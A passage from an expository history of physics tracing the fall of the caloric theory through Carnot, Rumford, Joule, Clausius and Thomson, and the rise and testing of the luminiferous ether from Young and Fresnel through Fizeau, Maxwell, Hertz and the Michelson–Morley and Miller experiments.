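1 − T_c/T_h,

where T_h and T_c are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. A power station with steam at 550 degrees Celsius (823 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 degrees (303 kelvin) can at best convert 1 − 303/823, or about 63 per cent. Of every 100 joules of heat, at least 37 go to the condenser. On Carnot's account of 1824 all 100 would have gone there.

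Carnot also deduced that the difference between the two specific heats is the same for equal volumes of all gases at the same pressure, which is very nearly right. But he deduced too that the specific heat of a gas rises as the gas expands, which is wrong for a gas such as air under ordinary conditions. This error came from assuming that caloric is conserved. In his engine, the gas takes in more heat from the hot body while expanding than it gives out to the cold body while being compressed. If no heat can disappear, the surplus has to come out at another stage, so Carnot concluded that the expanded gas must give out extra heat as it cools. In fact, the surplus becomes the work that the engine does. Carnot thought that Delaroche and Bérard's measurements, which Laplace had also used, supported him.

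### Rumford's cannon and Joule's paddle wheel

Evidence against the conservation of heat dated from the 1790s. Count Rumford, who supervised the boring of cannon at the Munich arsenal, noticed how hot the brass became. *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798) describes how he pressed a blunt steel borer against a brass cylinder that horses kept turning. After 960 turns in half an hour, the cylinder had warmed from 60 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit, but the borer had scraped off less than two ounces of metal. In another trial he surrounded the cylinder with water, which boiled after two and a half hours. He calculated that the heat would have brought 26.58 pounds of ice-cold water to the boil. The supply of heat seemed inexhaustible, and Rumford argued that anything friction could provide without limit could not be a material substance.

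Believers in caloric had reasonable replies. The borer might have released caloric that was latent in the brass. Rumford had found that metal chips had the same capacity for heat as solid brass, but this counted only against Irvine's theory, in which heat comes out because capacity falls, and did not rule out the caloric combined with the metal that Black and Lavoisier imagined. The chemist Claude Berthollet thought that hammered metal gives out heat because it shrinks. Two and a half hours of boring also could not show that the supply was unlimited. A quarter of a century later, Carnot still treated friction as disturbing the balance of caloric between bodies without creating any.

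Rumford also had not worked out how much heat a given amount of work produces. Nobody could yet derive results like those of Laplace and Carnot from the idea that heat is motion, so giving up caloric would have meant giving up a good deal of successful physics.

James Joule, a Manchester brewer and physicist, measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1845), he described an experiment in which falling weights, connected by pulleys, turned a paddle wheel in a can of water and warmed the water. He calculated that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as a one-pound weight does in falling 890 feet. By 1849 he had reduced the figure to 772.69 feet, and in 1878 he got 772.55. According to a later Bakerian Lecture at the Royal Society, also called *On the mechanical equivalent of heat*, these two results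 conclusively established that the ratio of work to heat is constant. The modern value is about 778 feet.

In his 1850 paper, Joule returned to Rumford's experiment. Rumford had remarked that one horse could have done the work, and James Watt estimated a horse's power at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 4.95 million foot-pounds over the experiment's 150 minutes. Heating 26.58 pounds of water by 180 degrees Fahrenheit takes 4,784 units of heat, so each unit corresponds to about 1,035 foot-pounds. This is a third too high, but reasonably close given that the apparatus lost heat to the air and nobody had measured the horse's work.

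The water in Joule's can did not wear away or shrink, so Berthollet's explanation did not apply. Joule also generated heat with electric currents from moving magnets, and checked that the heat was not coming from another part of the circuit. Anyone defending the conservation of caloric would have had to suppose that water and wire both held hidden stores of it, which never ran low and released caloric in the same fixed proportion to the work. Young (2015), in *Heat, work and subtle fluids*, gives Joule the major role in establishing the conservation of energy.

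### How Clausius and Thomson kept Carnot's result

Joule's work conflicted with Carnot's theory, which also seemed to be right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published an account of Carnot's theory in 1849 and kept the conservation of heat as an axiom, though he knew that Joule wanted to drop it. He admitted that the axiom left him unable to say what became of the work that heat could have done in an engine when it instead leaked along a metal bar from hot to cold. But he thought that dropping the axiom would lead to "innumerable other difficulties" and force physicists to rebuild the whole theory of heat.

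Carnot himself had already rejected caloric. In notes that his brother published decades after Carnot's death in 1832, he wrote that heat is motion and that work can be turned into heat and back. He estimated the rate of exchange at about 13 per cent below the modern value. One objection he raised to Berthollet was that a cube of lead, struck on each face in turn, keeps giving out heat without getting any smaller. But Carnot could not see why an engine needs a cold body as well as a hot one if heat simply turns into work.

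The German physicist Rudolf Clausius solved the problem in 1850, and Thomson followed in 1851. Both gave up the conservation of heat but kept the rule that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. This rule now needed a new proof. Suppose that a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from the furnace, turns 40 into work and passes 60 to the condenser, while a supposedly better engine turns 50 into work and passes on 50. If the better engine drives the other one backwards, the reversed engine uses 40 units of work, draws 60 units of heat from the condenser and returns 100 to the furnace. The furnace has then lost no heat overall, and 10 units of work are left over. Carnot would have called this work from nothing. If heat can turn into work, however, the 10 units of heat lost by the condenser account for it, so this alone does not make the better engine impossible.

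Clausius therefore needed another principle, that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. If the better engine runs on a smaller scale, it takes in 80 units, turns 40 into work and passes on 40. All its work now drives the other engine backwards. The condenser loses 60 units and gains 40, while the furnace loses 80 and gains 100. The only result is that 20 units of heat have moved from cold to hot, which would violate the principle. So the better engine can't exist, and Carnot's conclusion still holds. Thomson used a similar principle, that no engine can produce work merely by cooling something below the temperature of its coldest surroundings. These principles also explained why an engine needs a cold body.

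In a paper that the National Library of Scotland reproduces in *Lord Kelvin (1824-1907)*, Thomson now took it as a fact that heat is "not a substance but a state of motion". He and Clausius had removed the best remaining reason for believing in caloric, since physicists no longer had to choose between Carnot and Joule. Clausius also found that heat divided by absolute temperature, which he later named entropy, passes through a perfect engine undiminished, as Carnot had supposed caloric did. In a perfect version of the power station, 100 joules of heat enter at 823 kelvin and 37 leave at 303, and dividing the heat by the temperature gives about 0.12 joules per kelvin in both cases.

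## The ether as a successful theory of light, 1801 to 1888

When Clausius and Thomson gave up caloric around 1850, they and almost every other physicist still believed that light was a wave in the luminiferous ether. Christiaan Huygens had proposed such a medium in 1690. Isaac Newton preferred to think of light as a stream of particles, partly because a medium that filled space ought to slow the planets down, and most eighteenth-century physicists agreed. Physicists came to accept the wave theory in the nineteenth century because it made a series of correct predictions, more impressive than any made by the caloric or phlogiston theories.

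### Why a wave seemed to need a medium

A bell in a glass jar falls silent as a pump removes the air, because sound is a wave in air, but light still crosses the jar. If light is a wave too, something must remain in the jar to carry it.

The most careful version of this argument comes from James Clerk Maxwell, in *Ether*, an article he wrote for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1870s. It starts from an experiment in which a beam of light splits in two and the halves meet again on a screen:

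1. Either half alone lights up the whole screen, but together they leave parts of it dark.
2. Two portions of a substance cannot annihilate each other.
3. Light is therefore a process, and one half of the beam can be the exact opposite of the other, as a movement to the left is the opposite of a movement to the right.
4. A process has to go on in some substance.

Maxwell had also argued from energy in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865). Sunlight warms the ground about eight minutes after it leaves the Sun. During those minutes the energy is in neither the Sun nor the ground, so it must be in whatever lies between them, half as motion and half as elastic strain. The medium could not be air or glass, since vibrations travel about a million times more slowly than light through air, and tens of thousands of times more slowly through glass.

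The fourth step is the weak one. Maxwell pointed out that the experiment doesn't show what the process is, which might be a displacement, a rotation or an electrical disturbance. Physicists now think that electric and magnetic fields can exist and carry energy without a material medium. But every wave anyone understood in the 1870s was a motion of some material, and nobody had worked out an alternative.

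### Young's fringes and Poisson's bright spot

The English physician Thomas Young argued from 1801 that when two beams of light meet, their waves add up. A screen is bright where the two paths differ by a whole number of wavelengths, because crest meets crest, and dark where they differ by an odd number of half-wavelengths, because crest meets trough. In 1803 Young held a slip of card about a thirtieth of an inch wide in a narrow sunbeam and saw fringes inside its shadow. The fringes vanished when he blocked the light passing on one side of the card, even though light from the other side still reached the shadow. He also calculated wavelengths from Newton's measurements of the colours of thin films, and got about 1/36,000 of an inch for the deepest red and 1/60,000 for the extreme violet, both close to the modern values.

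The French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed this idea into a mathematical theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around edges. He treated every point on an advancing wave as the source of a small new wave. He calculated the brightness at any place on a screen by adding the small waves arriving there, allowing for the distance each had travelled. In 1818 he entered the theory for a prize offered by the French Academy of Sciences.

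One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Every point on the rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves passing the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. François Arago, another judge, tested this prediction with a metal disc two millimetres across and saw the bright spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

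This is among the strongest examples of a novel prediction, because Fresnel had not used the spot to build his theory and an opponent had derived it. Astronomers had reported a spot of this kind a century earlier, but the result is still novel by Musgrave's definition. Whether it supported the ether is less clear. Fresnel's sum needs waves that add and cancel, but it does not include the ether's rigidity or density, and philosophers still dispute whether the prediction depended on the ether at all.

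### A solid that planets can pass through

At first Young and Fresnel supposed that light, like sound, vibrates back and forth along its direction of travel. This made polarised light hard to explain. In *Wave Theory Of Light* (1884), a lecture he gave in Philadelphia, William Thomson showed his audience two plates of the crystal tourmaline. Light passed through both, but when he turned one plate far enough, they went completely black. If light vibrated along the ray, turning a crystal should make no difference.

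Fresnel and Arago found further evidence by polarising the two beams that produce Young's fringes. Beams polarised in the same direction produce fringes as usual. As the experimenter turns one beam's polarisation, the fringes fade, and when the two directions are at right angles the screen is evenly lit. Two vibrations at right angles cannot cancel, just as a push to the north cannot cancel a push to the east. By 1821 Fresnel had concluded that light vibrates only across its direction of travel, which makes it a transverse wave.

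A fluid cannot carry such a wave through its interior, because when one layer of it slides sideways, nothing pulls the layer back. A solid does pull back, and transverse waves cross it at a speed of

V = √(μ/ρ),

where μ is its rigidity and ρ its density. So the ether had to be some kind of elastic solid, although planets had been moving through it for as long as astronomers had kept records without any sign of resistance.

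Maxwell's estimate, with his arithmetic corrected, makes the ether about a billionth as rigid as steel, although popular accounts often say it had to be far more rigid than steel. He started from the measured heat of sunlight and assumed, following Thomson, that the ether moves by at most a hundredth of a wavelength as light passes. Light travels fast in such an ether because its density is so low that a volume the size of the Earth would have a mass of about 1,200 tonnes. These figures were minimums, because an ether that moved less would have to be denser and more rigid to carry the same energy.

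The ether's rigidity was puzzling because the Earth moved through it freely. George Gabriel Stokes, a physicist at Cambridge, suggested in the 1840s that the ether might behave as a solid under rapid vibration and as a fluid under slow movement. Thomson illustrated this with shoemakers' wax, which snaps like glass under a sudden force but flows under a slow one. When a slab of it is left in water with bullets on top and corks underneath, the bullets gradually sink through it and the corks rise. Light vibrates hundreds of trillions of times a second, whereas the Earth takes seven minutes to move its own width. Stokes had therefore shown that the ether could be both rigid enough to carry light and fluid enough to let the Earth through, but nobody had independent evidence that it resembled wax in this way.

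Treating the ether as an elastic solid raised a further difficulty, because such solids carry compression waves as well as transverse ones. When light strikes glass at an angle, some of its energy should go into compression waves, but nobody had detected any. In 1837 the English mathematician George Green proposed that the ether is almost impossible to compress, in which case these waves would carry away practically no energy. Fresnel's equations for reflected light agreed well with experiment, but Green's theory reproduced them for only one of the two directions of polarisation.

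In 1839 James MacCullagh, a mathematician in Dublin, proposed a stranger but more successful ether, in which each small piece resisted rotation but not changes of shape. His equations gave the right laws for reflection and for light in crystals, and they allowed no compression waves. But no known material behaves like this. A block of steel turned through a right angle has no tendency to turn back, and Stokes objected that MacCullagh's medium was inconsistent with ordinary mechanics. Around 1880, physicists noticed that MacCullagh's equations had the same form as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism.

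When he wrote his encyclopaedia article, Maxwell thought the elastic-solid theory still had problems. Reflection was easiest to explain if the ether vibrated at right angles to the plane of polarisation, but the splitting of light in crystals seemed to require vibrations in that plane.

### How much ether a moving body carries along

If the ether fills space and the Earth moves, either the Earth passes through the ether or it takes some of the ether with it. The oldest evidence on this came from the English astronomer James Bradley, who discovered in the 1720s that every star appears to shift slightly over a year. This effect, called stellar aberration, occurs because the telescope moves with the Earth, so astronomers must tilt it slightly forward to catch the light, as someone running through vertical rain tilts an umbrella. The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light,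 so the tilt is about 20 seconds of arc.

A wave theory gives the same tilt if the telescope moves through stationary ether. Stokes preferred an ether that travels with the Earth near the ground, and he accounted for aberration with special assumptions about how it flowed. Hendrik Lorentz showed in 1886 that those assumptions contradicted one another.

But a stationary ether seemed to conflict with an experiment that Arago had done in 1810. Starlight entering a glass prism should bend by a different amount when the Earth is moving towards the star than when it is moving away, and Arago found no difference. In 1818 Fresnel proposed that a transparent body carries along part of the ether inside it. His reasoning was as follows:

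1. Light travels n times more slowly in a transparent body than in empty space, where n is the body's refractive index. Fresnel assumed that this is because the ether is denser inside the body.
2. The speed of a wave falls as the square root of the density, so the ether inside must be n² times as dense as the ether outside.
3. When the body moves, it takes only the extra ether with it, which is n² − 1 parts out of every n². The rest stays still and the body passes through it.
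4. On average, then, the ether inside moves at a fraction 1 − 1/n² of the body's speed u, and light travelling in the same direction gains that much.

The speed of light in the moving body is therefore

c/n + u(1 − 1/n²).

For water n is 1.333, so 1/n² is 0.563 and the fraction is 0.437. For air it is only about 0.0006.

This is exactly the drag needed to hide the effect that Arago had looked for. It also explained later failures to detect the Earth's motion. Maxwell sent light through a row of prisms and back, then turned the apparatus round. The image did not move, but he noted that Fresnel's theory predicted no movement. In 1871 the British astronomer George Airy tried another test, using a telescope full of water. *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther*, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's paper on their more famous experiment of 1887, explains that light is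 a quarter slower in water, so the telescope's tilt for aberration should increase by a third. Airy found that the tilt stayed the same, as Fresnel had predicted.

Fresnel had designed his fraction to fit Arago's result, so a direct measurement of the drag was a much better test. Hippolyte Fizeau described such a measurement in *The Hypotheses Relating to the Luminous Æther* (1851). He used compressed air to drive water in opposite directions through two parallel glass tubes, each about a metre and a half long and 5.3 millimetres wide. One beam of sunlight went down each tube, reflected off a mirror and returned through the other tube, so one beam travelled with the water all the way and the other against it. Any difference in their speeds would shift the interference fringes where they met, while a change of temperature or pressure in one tube would affect both beams equally.

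The water ran at about 7 metres per second. Fizeau measured how far the fringes moved when he reversed the flow, and compared the result with the shift expected under each of three assumptions about the ether. He had already done a similar experiment with moving air. The table gives the shifts as fractions of a fringe width.

| | Water at 7 m/s | Air at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moving matter carries no ether | 0 | 0 |
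| Moving matter carries all the ether inside it | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Fresnel's partial drag | 0.40 | 0.0005 |
| Observed | 0.46 | no visible shift |

*Hypotheses on Luminous Ether*, Fizeau's fuller account, suggests a reason for the remaining gap between Fresnel's prediction of 0.40 and the measured 0.46. The light had passed along the middle of the tubes, where water runs faster than average. If the water there ran 10 to 20 per cent faster, Fresnel's prediction would rise to between 0.44 and 0.48. Fizeau guessed this correction from measurements of open canals. He had, however, kept changing the width of the fringes and the speed of the water so that he could not know what reading to expect. His 19 readings were scattered, but none was close to the value for full drag.

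Fizeau thought his experiment established Fresnel's formula, but he was less sure of the explanation behind it. He wrote that the idea of a body carrying along only part of its ether might seem so "extraordinary" that physicists would want other proofs.

Many physicists doubted the experiment too, so Michelson and Morley repeated it in *Influence of Motion of the Medium on the Velocity of Light* (1886). Fizeau's water had reached full speed only for an instant, but theirs, fed from a tank 23 metres above the apparatus, flowed for about three minutes at a time. It ran through brass tubes 28 millimetres wide and, in the later trials, more than 6 metres long. They used a small pressure gauge to measure how much faster the water ran in the middle of the tubes, instead of guessing, and found that it ran at 1.165 times the average speed. They concluded that light gained 0.434 of the water's speed,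 with a possible error of 0.02, which agrees with the 0.437 given by Fresnel's formula.

Fresnel's explanation still had a serious problem. The refractive index of water is about 1.331 for red light and 1.343 for violet, so the formula gives a drag of 0.436 for red and 0.446 for violet. The ether in a single stream of water would have to move at a different speed for each colour at the same time. Wilhelm Veltmann pointed this out in the early 1870s. Either there was a separate ether for each colour, or Fresnel's fraction did not measure the movement of any ether.

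Physicists now accept the formula and reject the moving ether. In Einstein's special relativity, the speed of light in flowing water, as seen from the laboratory, is

(c/n + u)/(1 + u/cn),

and when u is much smaller than c this is almost exactly c/n + u(1 − 1/n²). Fresnel had reached a correct and very unobvious formula by reasoning about the density of something that does not exist.

### The speed of light from electrical measurements

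Physicists had some reason to be wary of ethers. Earlier thinkers had invented ethers to move planets and to carry magnetism and even sensations, so many that Maxwell joked of space being "filled three or four times over". An ether that explained two kinds of phenomena would be more believable than one invented to explain only one. The English experimenter Michael Faraday had suggested that the medium carrying light might also transmit magnetic force, but he had no way to prove it.

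The evidence came from comparing two units of electric charge. One was based on the force a charge exerts on another charge at rest, and the other on the magnetic effect a charge produces when it flows as a current. The ratio between the two units is a speed, which Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured in Germany in the mid-1850s. They charged a condenser, a device that stores electricity, and calculated the charge from the condenser's capacity and the electromotive force. Then they discharged it through a galvanometer to measure the same charge by its magnetic effect. The ratio was 310,740,000 metres per second, very near the speed of light. According to Merz (1906), Weber does not seem to have seen any physical meaning in this.

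Maxwell did. In 1861 he imagined magnetism as the spinning of tiny vortices in an elastic medium. He calculated the medium's elasticity from the electrical measurements and put it into Newton's formula for the speed of sound. The medium would carry transverse waves at Weber and Kohlrausch's speed. In his 1865 paper he derived the same result from general equations for electricity and magnetism, without the vortices, and compared the electrical figure with three measurements of light:

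| Method | Metres per second |
|---|---|
| Weber and Kohlrausch, from electricity | 310,740,000 |
| Fizeau, light in air | 314,858,000 |
| Léon Foucault, light in air | 298,000,000 |
| Stellar aberration and the size of the Earth's orbit | 308,000,000 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second. Weber and Kohlrausch's electrical figure was nearly 4 per cent too high, but it lay within the range of the optical measurements. Maxwell stressed that the electrical and optical methods were independent, writing that the "only use made of light" in Weber and Kohlrausch's experiment was "to see the instruments". He concluded that light is an electromagnetic disturbance.

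Maxwell's theory also ruled out compression waves and removed the conflict between the elastic-solid theory's accounts of reflection and of crystals. It implied that the square of a transparent substance's refractive index should equal its dielectric capacity, which measures how much the substance increases the charge a condenser can hold. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann found that this was very nearly true of gases. Along the three axes of a sulphur crystal he measured capacities of 4.77, 3.97 and 3.81, against squared indices of 4.58, 3.89 and 3.59. Many liquids and solids fitted badly. Water, by modern figures, has a capacity of about 80 and a squared index of about 1.8. Maxwell attributed such mismatches to electrical experiments being far slower than the vibrations of light, and he was right that the speed of the vibration matters.

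Nobody had yet produced an electromagnetic wave by electrical means. Heinrich Hertz explained the difficulty in his 1889 lecture *Über die Beziehungen zwischen Licht und Elektricität*. The fastest electrical oscillations then known, in the sparks of Leyden jars, took about a millionth of a second each. If electric forces travel at the speed of light, they would spread over 300 metres in that time, so their effect would seem instantaneous across a laboratory. Hertz found that simpler conductors can oscillate at least a hundred times faster when they discharge, which shortens the wavelength to a few metres or less.

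In experiments he completed at Karlsruhe in 1888, Hertz made sparks jump between two conductors and detected the resulting waves with a wire loop that had a tiny gap. He placed a large zinc plate about twelve metres away to reflect the waves back towards their source. As he moved the loop between the source and the plate, the sparks in its gap grew and died away at regular intervals, because the outgoing and returning waves reinforced each other in some places and cancelled in others. A force that crossed the room instantly would not have produced this pattern. He then focused the waves with curved metal mirrors, bent them with a huge prism of pitch, and showed with a grid of parallel wires that they were polarised.

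### How sure physicists were

The leading physicists of the time thought the existence of the ether was beyond reasonable doubt. Thomson told his Philadelphia audience that it was "the only substance we are confident of in dynamics". He was more tentative about the details, calling his own idea that electric flashes might be cracks in the ether "hardly more than a vague scientific dream". Maxwell admitted that nobody had a consistent account of what the ether was made of, yet wrote that "there can be no doubt" that a material substance fills the space between the stars. He attributed John Stuart Mill's scepticism to something like "hereditary prejudice" from a time when too many ethers had been proposed. Some thirty years later, *The Ether and Ponderable Matter*, a chapter of a popular history of science, quoted Maxwell's verdict and reported that the authoritative physicists of the day all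 agreed with it.

Hertz explained the reasoning behind this confidence in his lecture. He argued that the wave theory of light was, "humanly speaking", a certainty, and that whatever necessarily followed from it was also certain, including the existence of a substance that fills space and can carry waves. He acknowledged that this substance had to be solid to transmit light and perfectly fluid to let the planets move through it. He called this a painful contradiction and hoped that the study of electricity would help to resolve it.

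Hertz's experiments were strong evidence that electric and magnetic forces travel as waves at a finite speed, rather than acting instantly at a distance as older theories held. They could not show that the waves needed a medium. Maxwell's supporters and opponents both assumed that a wave must be a wave in something, so there was no rival theory of waves without an ether that the experiments could count against.

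## The Michelson–Morley experiment, 1881 to the present

The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. If the ether is at rest, as Fresnel supposed, an ether wind should blow through every laboratory at roughly that speed. Light should then take slightly longer to make a round trip along the wind than one of the same length across it. Albert Michelson looked for this difference in 1881, and again with Edward Morley in 1887, but did not find it.

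### Why the effect had to be so small

The speed of the ether wind, v, would be about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, c. Nineteenth-century optical instruments could easily detect effects of that size, but Fresnel's partial drag implied that all such effects would cancel. Cassini and Levinas (2024), in *How the Michelson and Morley Experiment Was Reinterpreted by Special Relativity*, report that the French physicist Mascart finished a series of tests for these effects in 1874, using both sunlight and lamps. He found no sign of the Earth's motion and concluded that optical experiments reveal only how bodies move relative to one another.

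Timing a beam of light did not help either, because every method of measuring its speed on Earth sent the light out and back. Light that loses time travelling against the ether wind regains almost all of it on the way back. The remaining delay is about v²/c² of the total time, or one part in a hundred million, which Maxwell thought far too small to measure. In a letter that *Nature* published shortly after his death, he considered timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons instead, since their light travels only one way to the Earth. Astronomers had not yet observed the eclipses accurately enough for this.

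Michelson argued in *The relative motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous ether* (1881) that the effect was easy to measure using the wavelength of light as the unit of length. Over a round trip of 22 metres, one part in a hundred million is about 0.0002 millimetres, or roughly two-fifths of a wavelength of yellow light. Interference fringes can reveal much smaller changes.

### The two journeys

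Michelson's instrument, the interferometer, has two arms at right angles with a mirror at the end of each. Where the arms meet, a slanted glass plate reflects part of a beam of light along one arm and lets the rest pass along the other. The mirrors send both parts back to the plate, where they recombine and enter a telescope, through which the observer sees a row of bright and dark fringes. If one journey becomes one wavelength longer than the other, the fringes move sideways by the width of one fringe.

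A boat on a river shows why the direction of the wind matters. Suppose the boat does 5 kilometres an hour in still water and the current runs at 3. Going 4 kilometres upstream and back takes two and a half hours, but crossing 4 kilometres of water and returning takes only two. For light, let D be the length of each arm and suppose that the wind blows along one of them:

1. On the way out along the wind, the mirror is moving away from the light, which takes a time D/(c − v) to catch it. On the way back the plate is moving towards the light, so the return takes D/(c + v). The total is (2D/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²).
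2. On the other arm, the mirror moves sideways by vt during the time t that the light takes to reach it. The light therefore travels along the longest side of a right-angled triangle, and (ct)² = D² + (vt)². The return takes equally long, which makes the total (2D/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²).
3. Since v²/c² is tiny, the two totals are very nearly (2D/c)(1 + v²/c²) and (2D/c)(1 + v²/2c²). In the time between them, light travels a distance of Dv²/c².
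4. Turning the instrument through 90 degrees exchanges the two arms, so the difference changes from Dv²/c² in one direction to Dv²/c² in the other. The fringes should move by 2Dv²/c², measured in wavelengths.

Experimenters could not make the instrument's arms equal to within a small fraction of a wavelength, so they could not know where the fringes would lie without an ether wind. They therefore had to turn the instrument and look for a change in the fringes' position.

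### The Potsdam trial of 1881

Michelson was a young officer in the US Navy when he built the first interferometer in Berlin, with money from Alexander Graham Bell. Each beam travelled 1.2 metres out and back. The instrument was so sensitive to vibration that in Berlin he could measure the fringes only after midnight, and then only occasionally. He moved to a cellar at the observatory in Potsdam, where someone stamping on the pavement 100 metres away still made the fringes vanish. He also worried about temperature, because a difference of a hundredth of a degree between the brass arms would move the fringes three times as far as he expected the ether wind to move them.

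Michelson calculated that the Earth's orbital motion should shift the fringes by 0.08 of a fringe. He raised this to about 0.1 to allow for the Sun's own motion, which astronomers could only estimate. After correcting for a steady drift, he found shifts of 0.004 and 0.015 for the two pairs of directions he compared, and attributed both to experimental error. He concluded that the hypothesis of a stationary ether "is erroneous".

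However, Michelson had mistakenly assumed in his calculation that the ether wind would not delay light travelling across it. By step 2 above, the wind delays that light half as much as it delays light in the other arm. Alfred Potier pointed out the mistake to him in Paris the following winter, and Lorentz published a full analysis in 1886. The correction halved the shift expected from the Earth's orbital motion, to 0.04 of a fringe. Michelson's individual readings were good only to about a twelfth of a fringe, twice the corrected shift, so the trial was weak evidence against a stationary ether.

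### The Cleveland experiment of 1887

Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, accepted the correction and described a much better instrument. They fixed the optical parts to a slab of stone 1.5 metres square and 0.3 metres thick, which rested on a wooden float in a trough of mercury. The mercury let the slab turn smoothly without twisting the arms. Four mirrors at each corner sent the light back and forth across the slab several times, which lengthened each arm to about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. A wooden cover kept out draughts. The expected shift was now

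2 × 20,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.4 of a fringe.

The slab turned once every six minutes, and the observer took a reading at each of sixteen marks around the trough without stopping the slab. Michelson and Morley had found that when they stopped it, the effects of strain lasted at least half a minute. The published results come from six sessions of six turns each, held at noon and in the early evening over four days in July.

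At noon on 8 July the fringes drifted by about 0.6 of a fringe in an average turn of the apparatus, more than the whole expected effect, and the next day they drifted the other way. An ether wind would instead have moved them back and forth twice in every turn, because it has the same effect on an arm pointing into it as on one pointing away. Michelson and Morley therefore averaged the second half of each turn with the first and compared the result with the predicted curve. They drew that curve at an eighth of its full height, and the movement they found was still smaller.

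Michelson and Morley reported that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 of a fringe (0.02), and probably less than a fortieth (0.01). The shift depends on the square of the ether wind's speed, so the limits on the speed are less strict, at about 0.22 and 0.16 of the Earth's orbital speed. They concluded that the wind was certainly slower than a quarter of the orbital speed, about 7.5 kilometres per second, and probably slower than a sixth, about 5 kilometres per second.

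### What the result ruled out

The predicted shift of 0.4 of a fringe depended on several assumptions: that the ether was at rest, that the Earth moved through it at roughly its orbital speed, that light travelled through it at a fixed speed regardless of its source's motion, and that the stone slab kept its shape as it turned. The experiment showed that at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which one. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, likewise describes the result as a serious anomaly that did not by itself force a single conclusion.

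The obvious assumption to drop was that the ether is at rest. If the Earth carries the nearby ether along with it, as Stokes had proposed, there is no wind at ground level and the fringes should not move. The result therefore supported Stokes's idea, although Lorentz had already found a contradiction in Stokes's explanation of aberration. A particle theory, in which light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to that source, also predicted no shift, because the lamp turned with the slab. George FitzGerald and Lorentz soon suggested another possibility, that the slab became very slightly shorter along the direction of the wind.

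Michelson and Morley also suggested that the Sun's motion through the ether might have nearly cancelled the Earth's orbital motion in July. They thought this unlikely, but it was easy to test. If so, the two motions would add together six months later, producing an ether wind of about 60 kilometres per second and a shift of 1.6 fringes. They planned to repeat the experiment every three months but gave up the search and used their method to measure wavelengths instead. Later experimenters made observations at other times of year.

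Michelson did not take the result as evidence against the ether's existence. He ended his 1881 paper by quoting Stokes's regret that no decisive experiment could separate his theory from Fresnel's, and Michelson evidently thought he had now done one. He and Morley were more cautious in 1887. They regarded Fresnel's partial drag inside transparent bodies as "fully proved" and tested only his other hypothesis, that the ether is at rest everywhere else. They argued that any motion of the Earth relative to the surrounding ether was "quite small enough entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration".

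Michelson and Morley could not offer a replacement. They accepted Lorentz's objection to Stokes, and noted that if the ether was at rest relative to the ground, Lorentz's compromise between Stokes and Fresnel failed too. They suggested repeating the experiment on an isolated mountain peak, with a glass cover or no cover, in case the ether moved more freely there.

Cassini and Levinas point out that in the years immediately after the experiment, nobody concluded that there is no ether or that the speed of light is the same for every observer, although textbooks often say the experiment proved one or the other. Physicists had believed in the ether together with a description of how it moved, and they had good reason to think the description was wrong.

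### Miller's ether wind

Morley returned to the problem between 1902 and 1904 with Dayton Miller, a physicist in Cleveland. Their interferometer had arms of 32 metres and should have shown a shift of more than a whole fringe, but they found at most 0.015 of a fringe. In the 1920s Miller set up a similar instrument on Mount Wilson in California, in a shed with thin canvas walls so that heavy masonry would not block the ether wind. From thousands of noisy readings he extracted a small signal, which he took to be an ether wind of about 10 kilometres per second.

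This was a third of the speed that a stationary ether required, so Miller's result would not have saved Fresnel's theory. Miller thought the Earth partially carried the ether along, and Miller (1933) wrote that the hypothesis of an ether at rest in space "has always been in doubt". Physicists took his claim seriously. Michelson and Lorentz discussed it with him at a conference, and several groups tried to reproduce it. Roy Kennedy, working on the same mountain in 1926, found no more than about a tenth of Miller's drift. Kennedy had put a tiny step in one mirror, which let him judge small shifts by comparing the brightness on either side. K. K. Illingworth improved on this the next year, and in 1930 Georg Joos photographed the fringes in Jena.

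| Experiment | Arm, metres | Shift expected | Largest shift reported or allowed | Wind speed, km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, 1881 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Michelson and Morley, 1887 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 7 |
| Morley and Miller, 1902–04 | 32 | 1.13 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Miller, Mount Wilson, 1925–26 | 32 | 1.12 | 0.088 | 8 to 10 |
| Illingworth, 1927 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| Joos, 1930 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 1.5 |

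The speeds in the table are upper limits, except for Miller's, which he believed he had measured.

Miller's signal also had the wrong pattern. An ether wind from a fixed direction in space should seem to swing around the compass each day as the Earth turns. In one set of Miller's observations, the apparent direction only wavered around a line from north-west to south-east. Lorentz and the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring objected that such a wind could hardly come from space. In 1935 Gustaf Hammar enclosed one light path in a thick metal pipe plugged with lead to test whether heavy matter drags the ether. He found no effect.

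In 2006 Thomas Roberts offered a likely explanation of Miller's signal. He reanalysed the original data and found that the signals were not statistically significant. He also showed that Miller's method of processing the readings, which resembled Michelson and Morley's, could produce a regular signal from data that contained none. Fringes drift unevenly, and subtracting a steady drift from an uneven one leaves a hump. After the half-turns are averaged, this hump can look like the rise and fall that an ether wind would cause. This problem does not undermine Michelson and Morley's conclusion, because the method tends to create false signals and they reported hardly any signal.

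### Kennedy, Thorndike and unequal arms

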